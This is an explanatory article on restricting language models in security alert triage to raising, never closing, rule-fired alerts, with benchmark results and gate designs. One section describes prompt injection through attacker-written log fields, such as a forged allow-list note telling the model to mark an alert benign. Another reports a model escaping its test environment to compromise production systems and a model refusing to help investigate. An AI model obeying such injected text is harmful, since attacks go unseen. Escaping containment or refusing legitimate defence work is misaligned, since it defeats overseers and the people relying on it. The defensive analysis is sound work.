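# Escalate-only authority for language models over rule-based security alerts

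## How is a security alert made, judged and closed?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Its work starts with alerts, which are records that software creates when a detection rule, a fixed test on logged events, is met. In a large organisation, alerts arrive faster than people can read them, and SOCs increasingly have language models do part of the reading. Under escalate-only authority, a model may raise an alert's severity or add findings, but it may not close, suppress or downgrade an alert created by a rule. The reason for this limit and its drawbacks both depend on how alerts are created and closed, which is easiest to follow through a single case.

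### From a web request to an alert

In an invented example, the web server of a company that sells garden tools online receives a request from an unfamiliar address at 02:14 on a Tuesday. The request includes a user agent, a text field where a browser normally puts its name and version. Here it contains a lookup command aimed at Log4j, a logging library for Java programs. Old versions of Log4j had a flaw, called Log4Shell, that made them act on such commands when logging them. The library would contact a server of the attacker's choosing, and the attacker could then run code on the victim's machine.

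The web server answers the request and logs the time, the sender's address, the page requested and the user agent exactly as received. A central system called a SIEM (security information and event management) collects this log entry along with logs from the company's other machines, and runs detection rules on them all.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query, a pattern over the fields of a log record that the system tests against every record in the stream. A basic rule in Sigma, a common rule format, looks at one record at a time and keeps no memory between records, so the text of the rule determines whether a given record raises an alert. According to *Rules*, the documentation of the open-source monitoring system Wazuh, a rule has a detection block, whose conditions combine through "and", "or" and "not" into a true or false result,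 and a level from informational to critical. It can also list known false positives. Wazuh's sample rule fires on the names of Python database errors, because attackers who tamper with a database query tend to cause them, and it lists "Application bugs" as a known source of false positives.

The garden-tool company has a rule that fires when a request header contains a Log4j lookup. Security vendors publish such rules. Splunk's *Log4Shell JNDI Payload Injection Attempt*, for example, covers exploit strings in web headers, including the user agent. The 02:14 record matches, the rule fires, and the SIEM creates an alert with severity "high". Nobody has looked at this request and judged it serious. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that the rule's author usually sets the level in advance, for every record that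 will match.

### Severity, disposition and status

The new record has a few dozen fields, and three of them matter in what follows. Severity is how serious the matter would be, disposition is the judgement of whether the activity was an attack, and status is whether the alert is still open. Microsoft's *security alert* reference, which documents the alert format of Microsoft's security products, defines separate fields for them. The severity field gives the possible impact on the organisation's assets, and the status field can be new, in progress or resolved. Two fields cover disposition. The "classification" is true positive, false positive, or expected activity by a trusted user, such as security testing, and the "determination" names the kind of attack or the innocent explanation. At 02:14 the company's record has severity high, disposition unknown and status new.

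The fields can change independently. If the request turns out to come from a hired tester, an analyst sets the disposition to expected activity and the status to resolved, and the severity can stay at high. Analysts can therefore stop looking at an alert because someone has resolved it, marked it harmless, or left it open but lowered its severity so far that they never reach it in the queue.

Severity is an imperfect guide, partly because products define it differently. In Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, which covers its cloud product, high severity also reflects confidence that the activity is malicious, while low severity may indicate a harmless event or a blocked attack. Severity also does not separate real alerts from false ones very well. Uetz and colleagues ranked the alerts in eight datasets by severity alone and measured, in effect, how often a randomly picked attack alert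 ranked above a randomly picked false one. The average was 0.72, where chance gives 0.5, and in three of the eight datasets severity did no better than chance or barely better.

### Triage

The alert now waits for triage, where an initial judgement either closes it or passes it on for investigation. Larger SOCs divide this work by tier. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 investigates what they pass on, and tier 3 hunts for threats that raised no alarm and does forensic work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so if tier 1 closes an alert about a real attack, the attack can continue undetected. If tier 1 instead passes on a harmless alert, another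 analyst spends time investigating it and finds the mistake.

To judge the 02:14 request, the tier 1 analyst needs to know whether the server runs Log4j and in which version, whether it contacted the address in the lookup string a moment later, and whether the company has hired anyone to test its defences this week. The alert contains none of this. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*, and the interviews repeatedly showed that whether analysts can judge an alert depends on their knowledge of the local environment. They often lack that knowledge. One interviewee's team spent its time on a flood of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking team sat at the next desks and didn't know what the traffic was.

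If the server has a patched version and made no outgoing connection, the analyst records a failed attempt and resolves the alert. If the server did make an outgoing connection, the analyst sends the alert to tier 2 because the attack may have succeeded.

### Why rules fire on legitimate activity

A false positive is an alert on activity that is not an attack. Rules produce many false positives because they test records for patterns that legitimate work also leaves. In one case from Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, a shop sold a "drop table", presumably a folding side table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table, which attackers try to insert through web forms, so every sale set off the rule against that attack. The SOC could not turn the rule off because it needed it to detect real attacks.

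Many such alerts are what practitioners call benign triggers, in which the rule matched what its author intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation in that organisation. A common example is an alert about an outdated Java version that a company knowingly keeps running. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers rather than proof of faulty tools. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues later attributed at least 49% of the network alerts at an American supercomputing centre to benign triggers, including internal vulnerability scans, hired penetration testers and logging failures. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had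 set up to test the blocking system.

A team can narrow a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, making the condition "match this and not that", but an attacker may be able to make their activity match the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and U examined exclusions that name a file path in the main public collection of Sigma rules, and found that for 64% of them, a program without special privileges could match just by using the right file name. Rule authors also have reason to write broadly, because a rule that is too narrow can miss an attack. Much of the sorting is therefore left to triage.

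### Counting the errors

An example with invented numbers helps define the terms. In one week, the garden-tool company's server handles a million requests, 12 of which are attacks. For simplicity, each attack is a single request and raises at most one alert.

| | Attack | Not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fired, triage passed it on | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| Rule fired, triage closed it | 2 | 900 | 902 |
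| No rule fired | 2 | 998,998 | 999,000 |
| Total | 12 | 999,988 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 990 false positives, 90 take up an investigator's time. Four attacks are missed attacks, meaning that they never reach an investigator. Triage closed two of them, and no rule fired for the other two. Triage cannot recover an attack when no rule fires, because there is no alert to triage. Such attacks are not rare. In Yang and colleagues' data, network alerts could not have detected 4 of 11 successful attacks.

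Recall is the share of real attacks, or of attack alerts, that reach an analyst, and anyone reporting it has to specify which. Here triage passed on 8 of 10 attack alerts, a recall of 80%, but only 8 of 12 attacks, or 67%. The gap can be much wider in real data, since one attack may raise a thousand alerts. Yang and colleagues counted 1,114 alerts from successful attacks between December 2020 and July 2022. Of these, 1,101 came from a single compromised database server and the other 13 came from two other attacks. Triage that closed only those 13 would have a recall of 99% over alerts but would miss two of the three attacks.

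The base rate is the share of cases that are attacks in the first place: 12 in a million among the requests, 10 in 1,000 among the alerts. A low base rate swamps even a good rule. Let b be the base rate among events, r the share of attacks on which the rule fires, and f the share of harmless events on which it fires. The share of alerts that are real is then

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The company's rule fires on fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, but 99% of its alerts are false because harmful requests are so rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. Axelsson was writing about anomaly detectors, but the same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare. It also makes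 accuracy a poor measure of triage, since somebody who closed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 990 times.

Published base rates depend on what counts as an attack. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' later period. Including failed attempts, most of them network scans, raises the figure to 27%. The share of attack alerts varies even more across test datasets, from 1% to 98% in the eight that Uetz and colleagues used, so a method's results on one of them may be a poor guide to its performance in a working SOC.

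### Text that the attacker chose

The company's server wrote the log line for the 02:14 request, but whoever sent the request chose some of the words in that line. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the fields where this happens: user agents, web addresses, the contents of requests, domain-name queries and attempted user names. Even a failed login can put an attacker's words in the log, because the system records the attempted user name. The attacker needs no account and no access to the logs, and can put the exploit and a message to whoever reads the log in the same request.

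A detection rule checks whether the text in a log line matches a pattern. An attacker may evade the rule by writing the exploit differently, but cannot change how the rule works by putting instructions in the log line. A language model receives the log line and its own instructions together as text, and generates its output from both. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers are trying to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

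Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a model's input to change what the model does or concludes. In the running example, the attacker might follow the exploit string in the user agent with a note, supposedly from the SOC's administrator, that the entry is on the allow-list and the model should mark it benign. Pandey and Bhujang tested forged notes like this, among other attacks, on one small model, and some of them worked. A cover story is false but plausible context in attacker-written fields that makes an attack look like routine work and contains no instruction. Here the attacker might put the name of a testing firm and a job number in the user agent. This is awkward for defenders because analysts rightly close benign triggers every day on explanations such as an authorised test.

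### Advising and deciding

A SOC can use a language model as an adviser or a decider. An adviser summarises the alert, fetches related records and suggests a disposition, and a person then decides. Only the analyst changes the record, but bad advice can still do harm, since an analyst who reads only a misleading summary may close the alert. A decider changes the record directly. SOCs automated such decisions before they used language models. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that imitates analysts' actions, closing alerts it classes as benign and passing on critical ones. Tsegai and colleagues tested language models on the same choice. Pandey and Bhujang would keep the model as an adviser for high-severity detections, which would include the 02:14 alert.

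A SOC can set separate permissions for raising an alert's severity, lowering it, adding a finding, setting the disposition and resolving the alert. Which of these changes to the record should it let a model make when the attacker may have written part of what the model reads?

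## What may the model do under the escalate-only rule, and how is the limit enforced?

Under the escalate-only rule, a model may change a detection rule's alert only in ways that bring it more attention. The model therefore has no closing authority, which is permission to close an alert without a person having to look at it. The severity that the detection rule assigned is the alert's severity floor. The model cannot lower the alert below this floor, but it can raise the alert above it, which is called a promotion.

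### Permitted and forbidden changes

| Change to an alert that a detection rule fired | May the model make it? |
|---|---|
| Raise the severity | Yes |
| Add a finding, or open a further alert | Yes |
| Attach evidence, such as related log records | Yes |
| Request more data through read-only queries | Yes |
| Lower the severity below the floor | No |
| Set the status to resolved | No |
| Suppress the alert by hiding it or filtering it out of the queue | No |
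| Set the disposition to false positive or expected activity | No |
| Write an exception that silences the detection rule | No |

The model may not change an alert's disposition, because a SOC may filter its queue on that field, and a verdict of "expected activity" would then hide the alert as effectively as closing it. The model can still record a verdict in a separate field. ShadowMap's *AI security triage should show what it reviewed—and what it didn't* describes a commercial product that stores the model's verdict apart from the analyst's decision and lets the model write only to its own verdict.

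A mistaken exception can do more harm than a mistaken closure, since it affects every later event that matches it. Dhananjeyan and U give an example from a rule that detects credential dumping, in which an attacker reads passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. Someone added a fourth program, taskhostw.exe, to the rule's list of exclusions, and from then on the rule raised no alert when that program accessed LSASS memory.

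*AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites alert rules, though for cloud operations rather than security. The model merges overlapping rules and can raise their thresholds. A second agent then replays past alerts through the new rules to confirm that the critical ones still appear. This check can catch a change that would have hidden a known incident, but it protects less well in security, where the next attack may not resemble any past alert. *Security, Privacy & Safety*, part of a maturity model for AI in security work, lists it as an anti-pattern to give an agent a tool that can modify live detections with neither a validator nor a sandbox.

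The escalate-only rule covers only alerts that a detection rule fired. If the model notices an odd login while reading the surrounding logs and opens an alert about it, that alert has no floor because no detection rule fired it. The model can later withdraw the alert, and the SOC will still have every alert it would have had without the model.

### The rule as a formula

Suppose that severity runs from informational through low, medium and high to critical, and that the model may also answer "benign", which ranks below all of them. Once the model has replied,

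final severity = max(rule severity, model severity),

where "max" picks the higher of the two. A second condition concerns which alerts stay open. Let B be the set of rule-fired alerts in the analysts' queue before the model acts, and A the set of all alerts in the queue afterwards, counting only the model's own changes. Then

B ⊆ A,

meaning that every alert in B is also in A. A SOC needs both conditions. With only the first, a model could resolve an alert and leave its severity at high. With only the second, it could keep every alert open and sink an attack to the bottom of the queue.

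*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, contains the closest published description of this logic. It calls the pattern a "Fail-Safe Union", in which several sources each give a verdict on an ordered scale and the strictest verdict applies. Its example is a payment desk that can release, hold or block a transfer. Fixed rules cover the limits and blocked accounts, while a model checks the purpose line for signs of pressure, such as a claim that the chief executive has approved the payment by phone. Access-control systems have long had a similar device, "deny overrides", in which one applicable "deny" takes precedence over any number of permits.

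Handschuh and colleagues recommend the pattern when a wrongly strict outcome does much less harm than a wrongly lenient one, when the sources use different information, and when the cautious outcome leads to review by a person or a later step. Triage mostly meets these conditions. A detection rule matches patterns while a model uses context, and an open alert goes to a person. The first condition is less certain. A needless promotion wastes a few minutes and a wrongly closed attack can be a disaster, but there may be many needless promotions and analysts have limited time.

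Some figures for this pattern come from an invoice-payment agent that a team entered in a hackathon in October 2026. The agent was tested on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should not pay. The model alone paid 178 of those 300 and fixed checks alone paid 89, but the combination paid none, because the model and the checks missed different invoices. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. In an earlier blind run, before the team added some of the checks, the combination let through 29 of 600.

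### Three replies to the 02:14 alert

In code, the rule takes only a few lines:

```
ORDER: benign < informational < low < medium < high < critical

review(alert):
    reply = ask_model(alert, time_limit)

    if reply is missing, is a refusal, or breaks the agreed format:
        alert.model_note = "no usable answer"
        stop

    alert.severity = max(alert.rule_severity, reply.severity)
    add reply.findings to alert.findings
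    alert.model_note = reply.severity
```

No line of the program writes to the alert's status or disposition, so no reply from the model can change them. The Log4j alert from the garden-tool company enters the program with severity high and status new.

Suppose first that the model queries the network logs and finds that the web server contacted the address in the lookup string two seconds after the request. It replies "critical" and attaches the connection record. The alert takes the higher of the two severities, high and critical, so it moves up the queue, and the analyst who opens it starts with the most important piece of evidence.

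Suppose the forged note in the user agent, which describes the entry as allow-listed, leads the model to return "benign". The program keeps the higher of the detection rule's rating and the model's, so the alert stays high. It also stays high if the model is right and the request came from a hired tester. The program cannot tell these cases apart, so an analyst has to open the alert in both.

If the model does not answer before the time limit, the alert keeps its severity and status, and a note is added that the model did not answer. The analyst then handles the alert as the SOC handled every alert before it had a model.

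If the SOC runs the model on an alert more than once, the program above can overrule an analyst. For example, if the detection rule set the severity to high, an analyst lowered it to low, and a second run returns "benign", the program would set it back to high. Comparing the reply with the alert's current severity, instead of the detection rule's, avoids this, but a mistaken promotion then stays in place until a person removes it.

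### Why the limit belongs outside the prompt

If a SOC imposes the rule only by telling the model in its prompt never to close or downgrade an alert, the model can still disobey. It reads that instruction alongside the attacker's text, which may persuade it to ignore the rule.

Gravwell, which sells a security data platform, limits its AI agents through both software restrictions and prompt instructions. In *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit*, Smith (2026) asked David Fritz, the company's vice-president of research, what stops the agents from doing more than they should. The agents cannot delete anything under any configuration, and the software restricts a triage run to certain queries. Beyond that, Gravwell relies mostly on instructions in the system prompt. Fritz compared these to the system prompt of Claude Code, a programming tool, and said the model "can choose to ignore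 that." An agent with write access can also create and modify assets on the platform. A ban on deletion would therefore not be enough to enforce the escalate-only rule, because an agent allowed to edit an alert could resolve it without deleting anything.

Handschuh and colleagues call a policy that exists only in a prompt a "Prose Policy" and class it as a failure pattern. Nobody can test such a policy properly or review a change to it against known cases. The `max` line is easy to test. A detection rule can assign five severities and the model can produce seven results (six verdicts or no usable answer), so a tester can run all 35 combinations in a moment.

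The SOC enforces the rule by preventing the model from writing to the alert record. The model returns a short structured reply, and a separate program, the gate, checks the format, applies the formula and writes the result. The SOC also runs the model's tools under an account that can read logs but cannot edit alerts, detection rules or exceptions. These permissions matter most when the model is an agent that can call other software, because an agent with editing rights could bypass the gate. If the alert system uses a single permission for both raising and closing alerts, only the gate's account should have it.

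Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* tested a gate of this type on response actions, such as cutting a machine off from the network. The gate treats the model's proposals as untrusted. It rejects badly formed ones, checks the rest against a fixed policy, and allows them, blocks them or passes them to a person. The tests included 15 synthetic cases with injected instructions or spoofed logs, each run five times. Without a gate, the agent carried out harmful or incorrect actions in 22% of these runs. A format check alone reduced this to 18%, while the fixed policy reduced it to zero. In alert triage, a wrong "benign" verdict would also pass a format check, so the protection comes from the `max` line.

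Builders of such systems can lose track of which limits they enforce in code and which they only request in the prompt. *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails*, Mandal's description of a product from the security company Aurva, includes both kinds. One model call classifies an incident, and a later call writes the account that analysts read. Code copies the earlier classification into that account, so the later call cannot revise it. The rule that keeps internal identifiers out of the text exists only in the prompt, and Mandal warns that the system cannot guarantee it. The code also allows the model to apply the most serious label, "malicious intent", only if its reply includes a sequence of events or at least one attacker-like signal. A SOC could set a similar condition for promoting alerts.

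A correct gate is useless if the rest of the system bypasses it. Handschuh and colleagues describe a "Decorative Check", a check whose result the software records but never uses. An alert system would have this fault if it logged the model's attempt to lower an alert's severity and then lowered it anyway.

### When the model gives no usable answer

Models time out, go offline and return text that breaks the agreed format. They may also refuse, because evidence of an attack can look like a request for help with one. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* describes a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

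Handschuh and colleagues offer two defaults for when the model fails to answer. Under the "strict union", a failed call counts as a cautious verdict, so a payment desk whose model is offline holds every payment. Under the "rule floor", the rules' verdict stands. They suggest the floor where holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the cases the rules miss on their own, and they advise recording that the model was unavailable.

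For a SOC, the floor is usually the better choice because an alert that nobody touches stays open, whereas a payment that nobody holds at the payment desk goes out, and the money may be gone. If the garden-tool company treated every failed call as "critical", a week-long outage would put all 1,000 of its alerts at the top level, and the analysts would have no ranking to work from. With the floor, the company loses only the promotions and findings that the model would have added that week. An attacker also gains no more by provoking a refusal than by obtaining a "benign" verdict, because both leave the alert at its floor.

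Treating a missing or unusable reply as agreement by default is dangerous. Handschuh and colleagues found this mistake in two hackathon systems, one of which recorded an unreachable model as "yes", while the other recorded a reply in the wrong format as "clean". They also advise recording different failures separately so that a team can see whether its model is slow, broken or refusing. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams track their refusal rate, and suggests software that automatically sends refused requests to a second model that the team controls.

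### Who may still lower an alert

The escalate-only rule restricts only the model. Analysts and human-written deterministic exceptions can still close or downgrade any alert. In some SOCs, these exceptions close many of the alerts. At Elastic, a software company that makes a SIEM, the internal security team uses fixed queries to close obvious false positives, and its AI agents investigate only the rest. Databricks, a data company, runs programmatic checks on its low-severity alerts before any model sees them. The checks look for known harmless signals, such as trusted addresses and expected tools, and resolve 30% to 95% of those alerts.

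Software can also stop exceptions from lowering severity below a set level. Customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, can write rules that set matching security findings to a chosen severity or move them up or down one level. For some types of finding, these rules cannot assign the lowest level.

A written exception gives the same result on the same record every time, and a colleague can review it before it takes effect. An attacker cannot change its result through persuasion but may be able to match it, as with the exclusions that need only the right file name. Exceptions also accumulate, and Dhananjeyan and U explain why each one looks sensible to the person maintaining a noisy rule. That person can rarely remove the harmless activity that triggers the rule, and often cannot make the rule more precise because the log lacks the necessary detail. Lowering the severity leaves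 the number of alerts unchanged, and deleting the rule gives up its coverage. Adding an exception takes little effort and keeps the rule, but no process makes anyone revisit the exception later. A SOC can therefore adopt the escalate-only rule and still lose alerts to old exceptions.

A model may draft an exception for a person to adopt. Whether this respects the rule in practice depends on how carefully the person reads the draft. e2e-assure, a British security provider, uses the phrase "a rubber stamp with a pulse" for junior analysts who approve AI output they lack the experience to question. If analysts approve exceptions this way, the model in effect has the authority to close alerts.

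### The advisory-only alternative

A stricter design gives the model no power over severity in either direction. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built one for schools and universities. A rule engine first sets the alert's severity and selects a playbook, which is a prepared response plan. High-severity alerts may go straight to automatic containment, medium ones wait for an administrator's approval, and low ones go on a watchlist. The system calls the language model only after the severity and playbook are set, and the model cannot change either. The model writes an analysis and suggests what to investigate. A validator checks the text and replaces unsupported fields with values from the rule engine or from a stored knowledge record. If the model times out or returns something unusable,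 the system shows the stored record instead.

In the notation used above, this design has

final severity = rule severity,

whereas the escalate-only rule takes the higher of the rule's severity and the model's. The two give the same protection against downgrading. They differ when the model notices something that the detection rule could not. Suppose that a rule rates a login as low and the model connects it with a data transfer an hour later. In the advisory-only system the alert stays on the watchlist, and the model's warning helps only if somebody reads the analysis. Under the escalate-only rule, the model can promote the alert. The advisory-only design has an advantage of its own, which is that nobody can flood the upper levels of the queue by tricking the model into promotions.

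Huynh and colleagues also measured the effect of the model's advice on ten synthetic cases, each repeated three times. The output met all the automatic validity criteria in all 30 runs without the model, but in 18 of 30 with it. The validator had to correct the model every time, and using the model made the analysis about 38 seconds longer. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the test used only types of alert that the rules and stored records already covered. The result is a good reason not to call a model on routine alerts where it has nothing to add, but it doesn't show how often a stronger model would find something that deserved a promotion.

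### How common the limit is

Few systems have an explicit escalate-only limit in their documentation or code, and no SOC product appears to document this exact limit. The clearest examples are outside security operations. Handschuh and colleagues name five hackathon entries in which rules and a model could each only escalate, including a retrieval system for meditation texts.

Several security tools partly implement an escalate-only limit. In ShadowMap, the model cannot delete a finding or overrule an analyst, but it can move a finding out of the working queue into a separate list that analysts may open. The company's promise that the model "ranks, it never hides" covers only open network ports. Mandal's pipeline locks the classification in code, but at an earlier step the model can mark a group of signals "suppress", which drops it as noise. *Severity model*, the documentation of a detection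 library, describes something close to an escalate-only design. The library offers a severity floor as a setting and acts on the highest severity among the detectors that fire, but a language model "may downgrade or upgrade" the first result from a rule.

Other products openly give the model authority to close alerts. The AI analyst in Wazuh returns a verdict of "escalate" or "suppress" on each alert, and Elastic lets customers choose how confident its model must be before the software closes an alert.

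## How often do models close real attacks when nobody is deceiving them?

Letting a model close alerts is safe only if the model rarely mistakes an attack for routine work. In two studies from the autumn of 2026, models often made this mistake when nobody was trying to manipulate them. In one, the best of five methods dismissed 40% of the alerts that came from an attack. In the other, models closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detection software had found. Models did better in other tests, mostly where the testers gave them the evidence.

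### Alerts that the model has to investigate

Tsegai and colleagues built the benchmark ALERT-BENCH from a public dataset of logs in which a company network comes under attack over four days. They replayed the logs in order through Wazuh, whose rules raised alerts as they would on live traffic. They then sampled 1,247 of these alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless, roughly keeping the original mix. The dataset records what the attacker did, so the researchers knew which alerts came from the attack, and they hid this from the model.

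In each trial, the model starts with only one alert and must escalate or dismiss it. It can search for related alerts by rule, machine and time, look up events involving an address or user name, count alerts, and look for unusual patterns. A tier 1 analyst works similarly. The researchers tried five common ways of organising such an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

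| Method | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
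| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70%) |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other figures in the paper. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000.

Direct-Prompt dismissed 91 attack alerts but, by the paper's figures, escalated only about one of the 1,022 harmless ones. Analysts who saw only the alerts it escalated would find almost no false positives and might well conclude that the model was excellent.

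Most of the missed alerts could have been judged correctly. Tsegai and colleagues looked for attack alerts whose log line also appeared in harmless activity, ignoring the time and process number, and found only three among the 225. At least one of the five methods escalated 199 of the attack alerts, but all five escalated only 32. For most attack alerts, therefore, whether the same model with the same search tools caught them depended on how it investigated.

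### How the investigations went wrong

The researchers recorded every search and result in all 6,235 investigations, and the records point to three weaknesses.

The methods often dismissed an alert after searches that found nothing. In the garden-tool case, a model might look for outgoing connections from the web server but enter the wrong machine name or too short a period. The search would return no records, which shows only that nothing matched that query. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when they found no records. For harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

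This habit looks better than it is because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, 1,148 dismissals followed an investigation that found no records, and 937 of them were correct. A SOC that checked a few at random would probably be satisfied. The other 211 were attack alerts, and they made up 35% of all the attack alerts the methods missed.

The link between empty searches and dismissals does not prove that one caused the other, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder both to find and to recognise. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for the same 120 attack alerts, of which Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. This suggests that ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records much more often. Better searching would not prevent all the misses, since in nearly two-thirds of them the model had found at least one record and still dismissed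 the alert.

Self-review also made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Most of the new errors were needless escalations, and false positives rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. It mainly erred by failing to escalate attacks, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records and reached a different verdict from the same evidence. A SOC that adds an "are you sure?" step before closing an alert may therefore make its triage worse.

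The methods were also no more thorough before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a wrong dismissal is the worse mistake. They made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. Four of them made fewer successful searches before dismissals. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92, compared with 1.24 before escalations. GPT-4.1 can do much better. It missed only 3.1% of the same attack alerts in AIDA, a system the researchers designed around these findings.

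The 40% figure is based on alerts from only one attack scenario, which Tsegai and colleagues chose partly because it produced few alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning: guessing the addresses of hidden web pages and looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Only two came from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, and a SOC would worry far more about missing those. GPT-4.1 was also about a year and a half old when the study appeared.

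The 225 alerts belonged to a single campaign, so the miss rate also doesn't measure how often a SOC would miss an attack entirely. Direct-Prompt left 134 of the alerts open, and one might have been enough for an analyst to notice the campaign.

### Closed alerts and lost attacks

An attack is lost if the rules detected it but none of its alerts is still open after the model's decisions. Suppose the Log4j attack on the garden-tool company raises three alerts, for the web request, the outgoing connection and a new administrator account. If the model closes the first two, it has made two wrong closures, but the attack is not lost because the third alert is still in the queue. If the attack had raised only the first alert, one wrong closure would have lost it.

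Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted both wrongly closed alerts and lost attacks. He built a simulated company from what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people, 343 devices, 166 servers and about 415,000 logged events a day from 35 sources. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as a stolen login that leads from a laptop into the production systems, or an employee who misuses emergency access. It also adds harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as engineers responding to an incident at night. The simulator labels every event, so Canale could follow each attack from the logs to the analysts' queue.

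The alerts in this test came from a fixed scoring program that combines weak signals about the same person, device or service. It gives less weight to signals that fire often, and raises an alert when the combined risk is high enough. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, plus background such as the person's role, team and usual hours. If the model answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert.

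Canale ran the test over two simulated days and scored the last day and a half. During that time 73 attacks began, and the scoring program detected 39 of them. Fifty-nine of its alerts showed the model at least one event from an attack.

| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives left, per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts closed | none | 31 of 59 (53%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |
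| Attacks lost | none | 17 of 39 (44%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Recall over all 73 attacks | 53% | 30% | 37% |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, which would greatly help an overworked SOC. Gemini 4, the stronger of the two, wrongly closed fewer alerts and lost fewer attacks, but it still lost almost a third of the attacks that the scoring program had found.

Canale checked the events that the two models cited and found every one in the material they had received. On real attacks, more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. In his repeat test, a second run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so a SOC could not have caught the errors there by asking the same model again.

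Models missed fewer attacks when they had more information. Without the background on people and devices, flash-lite's recall on attacks fell from 30% to 21%, and it closed at least as many false positives. When Canale let Gemini 4 run its own searches, the model missed 9 attacks instead of 12 but left 9.3 false positives a day open instead of 3.3.

These percentages are rough because the test included only 39 attacks. A 95% confidence interval for Gemini 4's loss rate runs from about 19% to 46%, even if each attack counts as an independent trial. The company is simulated, and in some ways easier to defend than a real one, since every system keeps logs and the records link up. It faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of 200 people. A SOC whose alerts each come from one specific rule may see a different loss rate, because Canale's alerts combined several weak signals.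 Still, the test shows that a current model can lose many attacks when it may close any alert. Canale lost far fewer once a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close.

### Better evidence and real alerts

Models do much better when somebody else has gathered the evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested triage on 50 real attacks and 50 false positives. GPT-5 recognised 48 of the attacks and all of the false positives. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all of the attacks and 46 of the false positives. On a second set of 35 alerts, each model caught four of the five attacks.

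Their benchmark gives the model a selected recording of the network traffic behind each alert, while ALERT-BENCH makes the model search the logs. The models were also newer, so it is unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from each change. GPT-4o-mini, an earlier and weaker model, caught 43 of the 50 attacks when given the recordings, so the recordings probably account for a good part of the improvement.

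The largest test on real alerts is less encouraging. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) used alerts from Windows computers that analysts in a large SOC had already judged, and tested several general-purpose models with no special training on 1,000 of them. The researchers work for CrowdStrike, a security company that sells AI triage. Claude Opus 4.6 detected only 47% of the malicious alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 51%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 31%. When Opus called an alert malicious, it was right 96% of the time, but 46% of the alerts it called benign were malicious.

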